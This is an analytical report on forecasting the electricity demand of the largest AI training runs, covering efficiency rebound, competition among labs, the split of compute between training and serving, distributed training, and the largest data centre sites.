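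In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that reasoning models whose weights anyone can download improved about 52% as fast at a fixed pretraining loss as the best open models did overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The gains may also be uneven across tasks. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four capability measures showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, possibly because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at the kind of tasks it covers.

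Training compute could still keep growing, because reinforcement learning also needs computing and its results improve with scale. EPRI therefore expects growth in reinforcement learning to make up for any slowdown in pretraining. It also argues that a better-trained model can reduce the computing needed to serve customers, which gives companies that run expensive reasoning models another reason to invest in training. But OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users between 2023 and 2025 while its pretraining scores barely moved. Demand for AI can evidently grow for years with little improvement from pretraining, the part of training that has traditionally needed the largest clusters.

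Developers could also limit themselves. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such an agreement could limit pretraining even if customers wanted more capable models. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that companies would then have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, or could use the time to find better training methods. The effect on electricity demand would be hard to predict.

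### Customers who settle for less

For many jobs, a customer may not need the best model. Suppose a company uses AI to process invoices. An older model costs $10 per thousand invoices and makes 20 mistakes, and a newer one costs $40 and makes 10. The newer model is worth the extra $30 only if each mistake costs more than $3 to correct. If the next model costs $160 and makes five mistakes, upgrading again is worth it only if each mistake costs more than $24 to correct. At some point the company will stop upgrading, even if the models keep improving.

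People usually reply that better models create new uses. A company that is satisfied with its invoice software may still pay for a model that can write and test a large program, if earlier models couldn't. The IEA finds that customers increasingly use AI for reasoning, video and long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

There is little direct evidence of customers choosing older or cheaper models, and sales figures can be interpreted in more than one way. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to demand for newer models and enterprise products. Bloomberg's account, which Dina quotes, also credits aggressive price cuts, so lower prices may have attracted some of the new customers.

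OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn is just as ambiguous. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the main cause was the weak debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Customers may have wanted a better model and bought one elsewhere, in which case demand for the best models is strong. Or they may have seen no reason to pay more than they already did.

Sales don't closely follow the size of training runs. OpenAI has the largest run with a public estimate, but Anthropic has higher revenue, and most of its 2026 models reportedly used far less compute. Customers pay for what a model can do, so a developer that finds a way to provide the same capability more cheaply has no commercial reason to train a bigger model.

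### Better algorithms and more spending

The best-known example of training with less compute is V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with around a tenth of the training compute, and its training needed only about 3 MW of power. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success set off a debate about whether developers still needed enormous clusters.

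After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, each of the largest US cloud companies announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year, EPRI reports. EPRI gives this as an example of a broader pattern. Total training compute has kept growing even though better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year for a decade.

When efficiency gains lead to more use, economists call it a rebound effect. If an algorithm lets a developer train the same model for a third of the price, the developer can keep the savings or spend the old budget on a better model. It might even raise the budget, because projects that were too expensive may now be profitable. Customers can respond the same way. If the computing needed for a task falls to a third, total computing falls if customers run twice as many tasks, stays the same if they run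 three times as many, and rises if they run more than that.

Demand for AI seems to have grown by well more than enough to offset efficiency gains. The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If these centres did only one fixed type of task, they would have done about fifteen times as much work as in 2024. That figure is only an illustration, because the centres also train models and many tasks have become harder.

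There is a technical reason for efficiency and scale to rise together. Many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, according to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. It might improve efficiency by 1.1x in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4x in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer would need the larger run to get most of the benefit.

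The DeepSeek episode is weak evidence for a rebound. The cloud companies may have planned their spending increases before R1 came out, and much of the money went to capacity for serving customers. EPRI saw little sign of a ceiling on AI ability, but it concedes that if ability approached one, better algorithms would reduce scaling by letting developers reach it sooner.

Total computing can rebound without the largest training run growing. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's while its overall research budget grew. A developer can use the compute it saves for experiments or to serve more customers, and a forecast of total AI power would then be more accurate than a forecast of the largest run.

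### Investors and lenders

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that spending to rise another 75% in 2026, to around $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and natural gas production. At the estimated cost per gigawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, a site for an 11 GW training run would cost about $350 billion, half of the total expected for 2026.

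The IEA concludes that even these companies can no longer fund data centre investment from their own balance sheets, and that construction will need large amounts of outside capital. The growth of data centres and their electricity use will therefore depend partly on market sentiment, including what investors expect to earn from AI, and on interest rates and the wider economy.

Investors reacted quickly to the report on OpenAI's revenue on 4 December 2026. By that afternoon the Nasdaq index had fallen by 2.4% and Nvidia's shares by nearly 8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Nvidia also faced a separate report that day that it might delay a regulatory filing. One day's fall has little effect on the cost of a data centre, but a long decline would raise it substantially and could affect several companies at once, because OpenAI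 is a major customer of both Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle.

For now, shortages seem to limit growth more than a lack of money. The IEA describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections, chips and manufacturing capacity, and expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Such shortages would be unusual if buyers were losing interest, although some buyers may be ordering early because they fear delays.

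### What a slowdown would do to the forecast

In EPRI's middle estimates, training runs get 15% longer and hardware gets 42% more efficient each year. Compute can therefore grow about 1.63x a year (1.15 × 1.42) without any increase in power. The largest run needs more power only if compute grows faster than that.

If training compute grows 4.2x a year, the power needed for the largest run rises from 100 MW in early 2025 to 660 MW in early 2027 and about 11 GW in early 2030. If compute growth instead slows to 2x a year in early 2027, power grows by 2 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.23x a year, and reaches only 1.2 GW by early 2030. Developers would still be doubling their training compute every year, but the largest run would need almost 90% less power than the 11 GW forecast.

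The next table applies other growth rates from early 2027. The middle column shows how fast spending on the largest run would have to grow if a dollar bought 1.35x as much computing each year.

| Annual compute growth from 2027 | Annual growth in spending | Largest run in early 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2x | 3.1x | 11 GW |
| 3x | 2.2x | 4.1 GW |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.2 GW |
| 1.63x | 1.2x | 660 MW |
| 1.35x | none | 370 MW |

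Developers could increase their spending on the largest run by nearly 50% a year and the result would still be 1.2 GW, so that outcome doesn't require a crash. If they held spending steady, the power of the largest run would fall by about 17% a year. The site's load might not fall at all, though, because the operator would probably put the spare chips to other work.

The date of the slowdown matters almost as much as its size. If growth dropped to 2x a year in early 2028 instead, the largest run would need 2.6 GW in 2030. It would need 5.4 GW if the drop came in early 2029. If growth only paused during 2027 and then resumed at 4.2x a year, the largest run would need 2.7 GW in 2030, about a quarter of the original forecast.

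All these examples start from 660 MW in early 2027, which is probably too high. Astra's run probably needed about 170 to 280 MW. Starting from 300 MW in early 2027, growth of 4.2x would give about 5 GW in 2030, and growth of 2x would give about 550 MW.

Forecasts can also be too low. If compute grew from 2027 at 4.9x a year, the top of EPRI's range, the 660 MW run would become an 18 GW run by 2030, assuming the power were available. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. If those advances worked best in very large runs, developers would have a strong reason to carry out such runs. The IEA considers shortages likely to hold back electricity demand in the next few years, but it thinks demand could be higher than expected after 2030, once suppliers have expanded and more customers have taken up energy-intensive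 uses.

Slow growth in training runs one year also doesn't guarantee slow growth the next. A developer that used all of an existing one-gigawatt site for a single training run could increase the record power draw by more than 3.5x without waiting for a new building. That increase would exceed the highest annual growth in EPRI's forecast.

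## Many labs, and the split of power between training and serving

Competition could also keep training runs smaller than the forecast. If many AI labs divide the available money and chips, perhaps none will have enough for a multi-gigawatt run. The power formula has no term for the number of labs, so it can't be used to predict whether this will happen. The effect of competition depends on how the labs compete, and it differs for the largest run, all training, total AI power and the size of the largest site.

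### Three ways to share a market

Suppose a single lab has 4,000 MW of AI computing. Its final training run (F) uses 400 MW, its experiments (E) use 1,600 MW, and serving customers (S) uses 2,000 MW. Three more labs then enter the market.

The labs might share a fixed budget. With n labs of equal size, each final run draws F/n, or 100 MW, but the runs still add up to F. Power for experiments and serving doesn't change either, so total AI power stays at F + E + S. If the shares are unequal and the leading lab has a share w, the largest run draws w × F.

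Alternatively, each lab might match the leader. The largest run still draws 400 MW, but four labs now each do a run of that size, so training takes nF, or 1,600 MW. If each lab also does its own experiments, those take nE, or 6,400 MW. The labs are competing for the same customers, so serving still takes 2,000 MW. The total is n(F + E) + S, or 10,000 MW.

The newcomers might instead serve the first lab's model, or a close copy, without training their own. The first lab then loses a fraction L of its revenue and cuts its training and experiments by the same fraction. Copies are cheaper, so customers use more AI and serving grows by a fraction g. Total power is (1 − L)(F + E) + (1 + g)S. If the lab loses half its revenue and serving grows by 40%, the final run draws 200 MW, experiments 800 MW and serving 2,800 MW.

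| Peak power, MW | Largest run | All training | All AI computing | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 400 | 400 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Four labs share the budget | 100 | 400 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Four labs match each other | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 400 |
| One trains, three copy | 200 | 200 | 3,800 | 200 |

The last column assumes that every lab trains on a campus built to fit its run and does its other work elsewhere. If the 400 MW campus already existed, its owner would probably keep it running with other work.

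So a forecast of the largest run would be too high if labs shared a budget or copied each other, but not if they matched each other. Total AI power falls only if labs copy each other and serving grows too little to make up for the cuts. In this example, research and serving start out equal, so the total falls when g is smaller than L.

Matching is expensive because the four labs use 8,000 MW for research and training and 2,000 MW to serve customers, whereas the single lab used equal amounts for both. Investors might fund this for several years while they wait to see who wins. After that, some labs would have to merge, drop out or train smaller models, and the market would look more like one with a shared budget.

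A shared budget also changes the forecast less than the table suggests. The historical trend comes from an industry that already had several labs, so the number of labs matters only if the market becomes more fragmented than it was. If that fragmentation cut the largest run to a quarter of its expected size, runs would reach the original size about a year and a half late at EPRI's middle growth rate of 2.57x a year.

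### Five labs of similar size

The leading labs are closer in size than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five of them used for research, training and serving in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
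| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both also use their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and ads to show people.

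The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the worldwide total in operation at about 16 million if chips take three months to install after sale, and 12 million if they take six. The labs' share was therefore between 38 and 51%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and other kinds of AI such as image generation and biology.

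Chinese labs are much smaller by some measures. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

So far, the labs' growth hasn't come at one another's expense, as it would if they were dividing a fixed budget. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW, while Anthropic was also expanding. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

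In the short term, however, the chip shortage works much like a fixed budget. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A lab that wants more chips next year has to outbid another buyer, so an extra bidder reduces every other lab's share without changing total AI power.

Over several years, the market could become more concentrated. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. For the two companies to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch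 AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

The power used by the largest training run can't grow faster than total AI power indefinitely. It can do so only while its lab gains a larger share of the world's computing or puts a larger share of its own computing into a single run.

### Labs that rent from rivals

Owning a large site and training a large model are increasingly separate businesses. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, agreed to rent computing capacity at both its Memphis sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that further deals had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion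 by October. SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google.

SpaceX is still training its own models. In a stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while offering some capacity to outside customers.

Anthropic's other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first. According to Forlini, Anthropic has started leasing data centres through other partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, to depend less on its rivals.

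Under such deals, the load a utility serves at a lab's site need not depend on the lab's success. A lab that falls behind can rent out its site. There may then be one fewer company training the largest models, while the site draws as much power as before. With a 90-day notice period, the work at a site can also change much faster than anyone could build a substation.

### Counting the largest models

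Counting models is another way to judge how crowded the frontier will become. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first such model in its data was Grok 3, in February 2025.

Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing and the length of runs. It then assumed that smaller models would be distributed below that run as they have been since 2010, and drew random samples to count how many models passed each threshold. It counted a base model and its later refinements as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once.

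| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

The top two rows are weak evidence about competition for the largest run, because a fixed threshold gets easier to pass every year. If training compute grew 4.2x a year from Grok 3, the largest run at the start of 2030 would take about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, thousands of times the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Hundreds of models could pass that threshold while only two or three labs came close to the leader.

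The third row is more useful. It counts models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, including the largest. The median of 11 comes from extending past growth of 11% a year, although the historical trend is weak. The conservative figure of 3 is the typical number in past years.

In these scenarios, training runs are larger when there are more competitors, whereas splitting a fixed budget among more labs would make each run smaller. Epoch AI assumed that only one or two developers would invest heavily if progress disappointed, while a boom would attract many labs and much more money for each. This assumption is reasonable because the same expectations of profit would drive both the number of labs and how much each one spends.

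Limited power could keep many labs from training at the same scale as the leader. When Epoch AI added up all the training runs in its early scenarios, the median and aggressive scenarios needed an unreasonable amount of power in 2030, so it lowered the investment figures. If the leading lab were already struggling to find enough electricity, fifty labs could not all match it.

EPRI cites a forecast by Cottier and colleagues that training all models in 2030 could take about five times as much compute as the largest run alone. The average power needed would be less than five times the largest run's, because the runs won't all happen at once. If the largest run draws 4 GW for 200 days, five times as much training uses as much energy as drawing 4 GW for 1,000 days. Spread over a year, that averages about 11 GW, or 2.7 times the power of the largest run.

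### Models that competitors can copy

A company can offer AI without training a large model. It can download an open-weight model, one whose adjustable numbers the developer has published. It can distill a better model, which means training a smaller or cheaper one on the better model's answers. Or it can host another developer's model and charge for access.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is wider in some areas, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

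The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test data are public and eight to ten months where they are private, possibly because developers have trained on the public questions or similar ones. If so, the longer lag is a better guide to ordinary use.

The lag limits how long a lab has to earn back the cost of training. Suppose a new model brings in $500 million a month more than it costs to run, until a free model of the same quality appears. A lead of four months is then worth $2 billion, and a lead of eight months is worth $4 billion. If copying gets faster, the largest training run a lab can justify gets smaller, even if customers use more AI.

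Not all customers will switch when a copy appears. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that many people still pay for the most intelligent model and that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The cost of a task falls sharply only once an open model can do it. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive work, such as automating routine business processes. If both claims are right, open models will mostly take the older and cheaper part of the market, and the labs that pay for the largest runs will keep much of their revenue.

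Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI receives only part of the revenue. Most estimates of OpenAI's computing leave these servers out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* indicates that whether such servers are included changes its estimates by around 10 to 25% for the developers affected. The servers use power whoever controls them, so adding up only what each lab controls underestimates the power used for serving.

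Distillation is harder to measure because a developer that copies another's model has no reason to disclose it. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. MiniMax also spent heavily on its own experiments, which suggests that copying does not fully replace research.

### Final runs are the smaller part of research

EPRI concluded in 2025, from limited evidence, that leading labs used similar amounts of computing for training and serving. OpenAI had projected spending $3 billion on training and $2 billion on serving in 2024, in addition to research. Google reported in 2022 that serving had used 60% of its machine-learning energy over three years and training 40%. At Facebook, now Meta, the power split that year was 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for serving, but those figures may predate its work on very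 large language models.

EPRI also takes a theoretical argument from Erdil (2024). More training can make a model cheaper to serve, so a lab that spends much more on one than the other can often save money by shifting some of its spending to the other. Suppose doubling the training budget cuts serving costs by 20%. A lab that spends $100 million on training and $900 million on serving could double its training budget for $100 million and save $180 million on serving. If it spent $500 million on each, doubling the training budget would cost $500 million and save only $100 million. The real trade-off is less simple, but it makes an extreme split unlikely to last.

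Newer figures are mixed. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. If that total excludes models hosted by cloud partners, and including them would raise it by 25%, serving would make up just under half.

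*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs take less than a quarter of research and development spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest pays for experiments, unreleased models and generating artificial training data.

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
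| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched that spending to models released one quarter later, since developers pay for computing before a model comes out. They estimated the cost of each final training run by dividing its compute by the amount one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of renting a chip.

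For example, an Nvidia H800 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, it does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour. A model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train would need 3.4 million chip-hours, or $7.6 million at $2.25 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allowed rents from $1.50 to $3.00 and utilisation from 15 to 35% for most training, with lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values.

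The estimate for OpenAI required more guesswork. Reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which makes research $2 billion in 2024 and the total $5 billion. Most of the spending on final training runs went to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of these ranges give 214 million chip-hours, or about $480 million at $2.25 per chip-hour.

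These percentages have wide margins of error. One video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs, and its cost could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes experiments for those models. The study also measures spending rather than computing operations. Chips used for experiments often sit idle between jobs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

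Even so, the results make it more likely that total power rises when new labs match the leader. If the three new labs in the earlier example could copy the leader's methods and skip their own experiments, each would add only a 400 MW run, and the total would be 5,200 MW instead of 10,000 MW. Smaller labs do learn from leaders, but Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the idea that followers need less research, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

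Final training runs at the five leading labs take about 2 to 4% of the world's AI computing over a year, if those labs use 38% of the total, put half of that into research and development, and use 10 to 23% of the research and development share for final runs. The estimate is rough because it mixes spending with chip counts and applies a few companies' ratios to all five labs.

A training run takes a much larger share of a lab's compute while it is under way than it does over a full year. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, so it had perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024. GPT-4.5's cluster would have been between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's total. A site that hosts such a run needs enough power for the peak, even if the run adds little to the annual total.

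### Why the load stays when a run ends

The owner of a training cluster has a strong reason to find more work for it, because the chips are already paid for and turning them off saves very little. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 12 cents an hour, while the chip rents for around $2 an hour. Even a tenth of that rent would cover the electricity.

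Most other work is less demanding than a large training run. Serving doesn't need tens of thousands of chips on one network, so an operator can divide a training cluster into many small groups of chips, each running a copy of a model. The operator can also use these groups for experiments or smaller training runs.

Chips that finish a training run won't be idle for long while demand for tokens grows faster than the capacity to process them. In *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing 3 to 4x a year, while demand is growing by about 10x.

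Newer equipment may still displace old training clusters. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for raw computing capacity, so newer chips seem better suited to serving. If supply caught up with demand, operators would presumably turn off the least efficient chips first.

Suppose a lab cuts its final training run from 400 to 200 MW and uses 90% of the freed chips for serving. Its load falls by only 20 MW. But the cut can still reduce future construction. If the lab had planned to build 1,000 MW of new serving capacity next year, it can now build 820 MW and serve the same customers. When chips are scarce, it would probably build the full 1,000 MW anyway, because it has more customers than it can serve.

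Contracts also slow the response. According to Forlini, Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, including agreements that last up to 20 years. If it needs less than it has ordered, it will have a strong incentive to use or resell the rest.

Weak demand for new frontier models could therefore reduce the power used for training without reducing total AI power by the same amount. But if demand for AI in general fell, serving would shrink along with training, and there would be less demand for the spare chips.

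### Forecasting total power from chips and spending

Researchers forecast total AI power demand by estimating how much power AI uses now and how quickly companies are adding chips, rather than by starting from the largest training run.

RAND worked out the starting point from electricity use. The world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 GW. AI accounted for about 15% of that, or 7 GW. If AI equipment draws 70% of its capacity on average, its total capacity is about 10 GW. EPRI got a similar answer by counting chips. The world had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s in mid-2024, and at 1,500 watts each they needed 6 GW. Growth over the following months would have raised that to around 9 GW by 2025.

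EPRI then tried four growth rates.

| Trend extended to 2030 | Annual growth | World AI power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia computing, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
| Capital spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW |
| Capital spending, at Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast rate | 5% | 60 GW |

The growth rate in the first row, 1.64x, is 2.3x growth in computing divided by 1.4x growth in efficiency. The second row uses the middle of a 30 to 100% range for how quickly manufacturers could expand production, and assumes customers would buy everything they made.

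The spending rows have to be converted from dollars to watts. EPRI assumed that about half of AI capital spending goes on chips. On that assumption, the $371 billion that Bloomberg expected companies to spend in 2025 would buy about 5 million Nvidia B200s, which would draw 10 GW at 2,000 watts each. Computing per dollar and computing per watt improve at similar rates, so the power demand added by each dollar of spending stays roughly constant.

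EPRI's 100 GW figure looks low given its own assumptions. EPRI describes adding 14 GW in 2025, with annual additions then growing 40% a year through 2029. With the 10 GW baseline, that comes to about 160 GW.

The conversion from spending to power has been reasonably accurate so far. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to invest about $700 billion in 2026, which would buy 19 GW at EPRI's ratio. World AI power has grown from about 30 GW at the end of 2025 to perhaps 50 GW now. The match is partly luck, since not all of that spending is for AI and new chips take months to install.

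The starting point has proved less accurate. If EPRI's 64% annual growth continued from 30 GW at the end of 2025, total AI power would reach about 220 GW at the start of 2030, rather than 120 GW. By July 2026, Ostrovsky thought AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030. A year earlier, EPRI had put that figure at just over 50 GW.

Other analysts forecast power demand for all data centres from utilities' plans or server shipments. One estimate cited by EPRI starts with 40 GW in the United States and adds 15% a year to reach 90 GW by 2030. Forecasting the total avoids deciding which servers count as AI. But AI is growing much faster than the rest, so a single growth rate will miss the acceleration in total demand as AI's share rises.

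The two kinds of forecast can be checked against each other. In early 2025, a 100 MW training run used about 1% of the world's AI power. GPT-6 Astra's run probably drew 170 to 280 MW, about 0.5% of the current total. EPRI's middle projection for the largest run in 2030 is 11 GW, which would be 5% of a 220 GW total. For both figures to be right, the largest run's share would have to grow about tenfold.

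An 11 GW training run would be hard for any one lab if many labs shared the world's AI power. If two labs each had a quarter of that power in 2030, one of them could do the run with a fifth of its computing. If five labs shared half the world's AI power equally, the run would take half of a lab's computing, which is the largest share OpenAI is likely to have used for GPT-4.5. If ten labs shared that half, a lab would have to stop serving customers and use every chip it had.

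## Why the largest training runs sit at one site, and how far they can spread

A lab with enough chips for an 11 GW training run would still have to make them work together. The chips exchange results every few seconds, which gets harder with distance, so the lab can't simply add up the capacity of its data centres. Developers have mostly avoided this problem by putting their largest runs on a single campus. If they start spreading runs over many campuses, the power used by the largest run will no longer indicate how much any one grid has to supply.

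### How thousands of chips train one model

At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to improve its predictions. The result, called the gradient, contains one number for every parameter.

Developers usually share the work through data parallelism:

1. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model.
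2. Each group takes a different part of the batch and calculates a gradient from it.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. Every group makes the same changes to its copy and moves on to the next batch.

The copies have to stay identical, so no group can move on until the slowest has finished. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, explains that one slow part holds up the entire job and leaves the other GPUs idle.

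A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy is spread across many. Developers can split individual calculations between chips (tensor parallelism) or give each chip different layers of the model (pipeline parallelism). Tensor parallelism in particular needs constant communication, so developers keep it among chips that are very close together. Data parallelism is the obvious choice between distant sites because it needs only one exchange per training step.

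A developer can make each training step longer by using a larger batch, so that the chips exchange gradients less often. A larger batch also makes the gradient more accurate, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text improves it very little. The critical batch size grows more slowly than the amount of training data, roughly as its square root.

This limit is why large clusters need fast links. Suppose a batch takes 10 seconds to process and exchanging gradients takes 0.1 seconds, which adds 1% to the run time. With ten times as many chips, the same batch takes one second, but the gradient is the same size, so the exchange still takes 0.1 seconds and now adds 10%.

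Large clusters also break down more often. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its Muse Wonder models at its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, where a fault in one server can slow or stop the whole job. Meta had about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean one every 28 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Even so, more than 85% of the time in its pretraining runs was productive, and Meta has since reduced interruptions to fewer than one per 54,000 GPU-hours. Long-distance links would add more parts that can fail.

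### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link can carry each second. Latency is how long data takes to arrive, even when there is very little to send.

If each number in the gradient takes up 16 bits, a model with one trillion parameters has a gradient of 16 terabits (16 trillion bits). An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would need 27 minutes to send it, whereas a dedicated link of 100 terabits a second would need 0.16 seconds. Latency is much less of a problem. A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so the one-way delay between two sites 1,000 km apart is only five milliseconds.

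Adding more sites doesn't require much more bandwidth on each link. The sites can form a ring and pass partial sums around it until each one has the combined gradient. Each link then carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction per step, whether the ring has five sites or fifty, although a longer ring increases latency.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI recorded the largest single site by computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents. The last row was still a projection when Epoch AI published the list in June 2026.

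| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 690,000 |
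| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.1 million |

Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million slightly early, in mid-June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. By the end of November it had about 1.48 million. Epoch AI ranked Abilene second with 1.02 million, followed by New Carlisle with 818,000, Prometheus with 770,000 and Fairwater Atlanta with 769,000.

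Some sites missed their projections. In June, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 that month and Prometheus to reach one million by October. Its *AI data centers updates* shows that New Carlisle reached 820,000 only in mid-October, and that Prometheus was still about a quarter short of one million at the end of November.

The site with the most computing capacity doesn't always need the most power. New Carlisle has about 25% more IT power than Abilene, yet Abilene has about 25% more computing capacity. Amazon's chips at New Carlisle need around 1,270 watts for each H100 equivalent, compared with 810 watts for the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

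Most of the capacity at the largest planned sites doesn't exist yet. The table combines Epoch AI's early November projections with its latest operating figures.

| Site | Operating IT power | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | under 636 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
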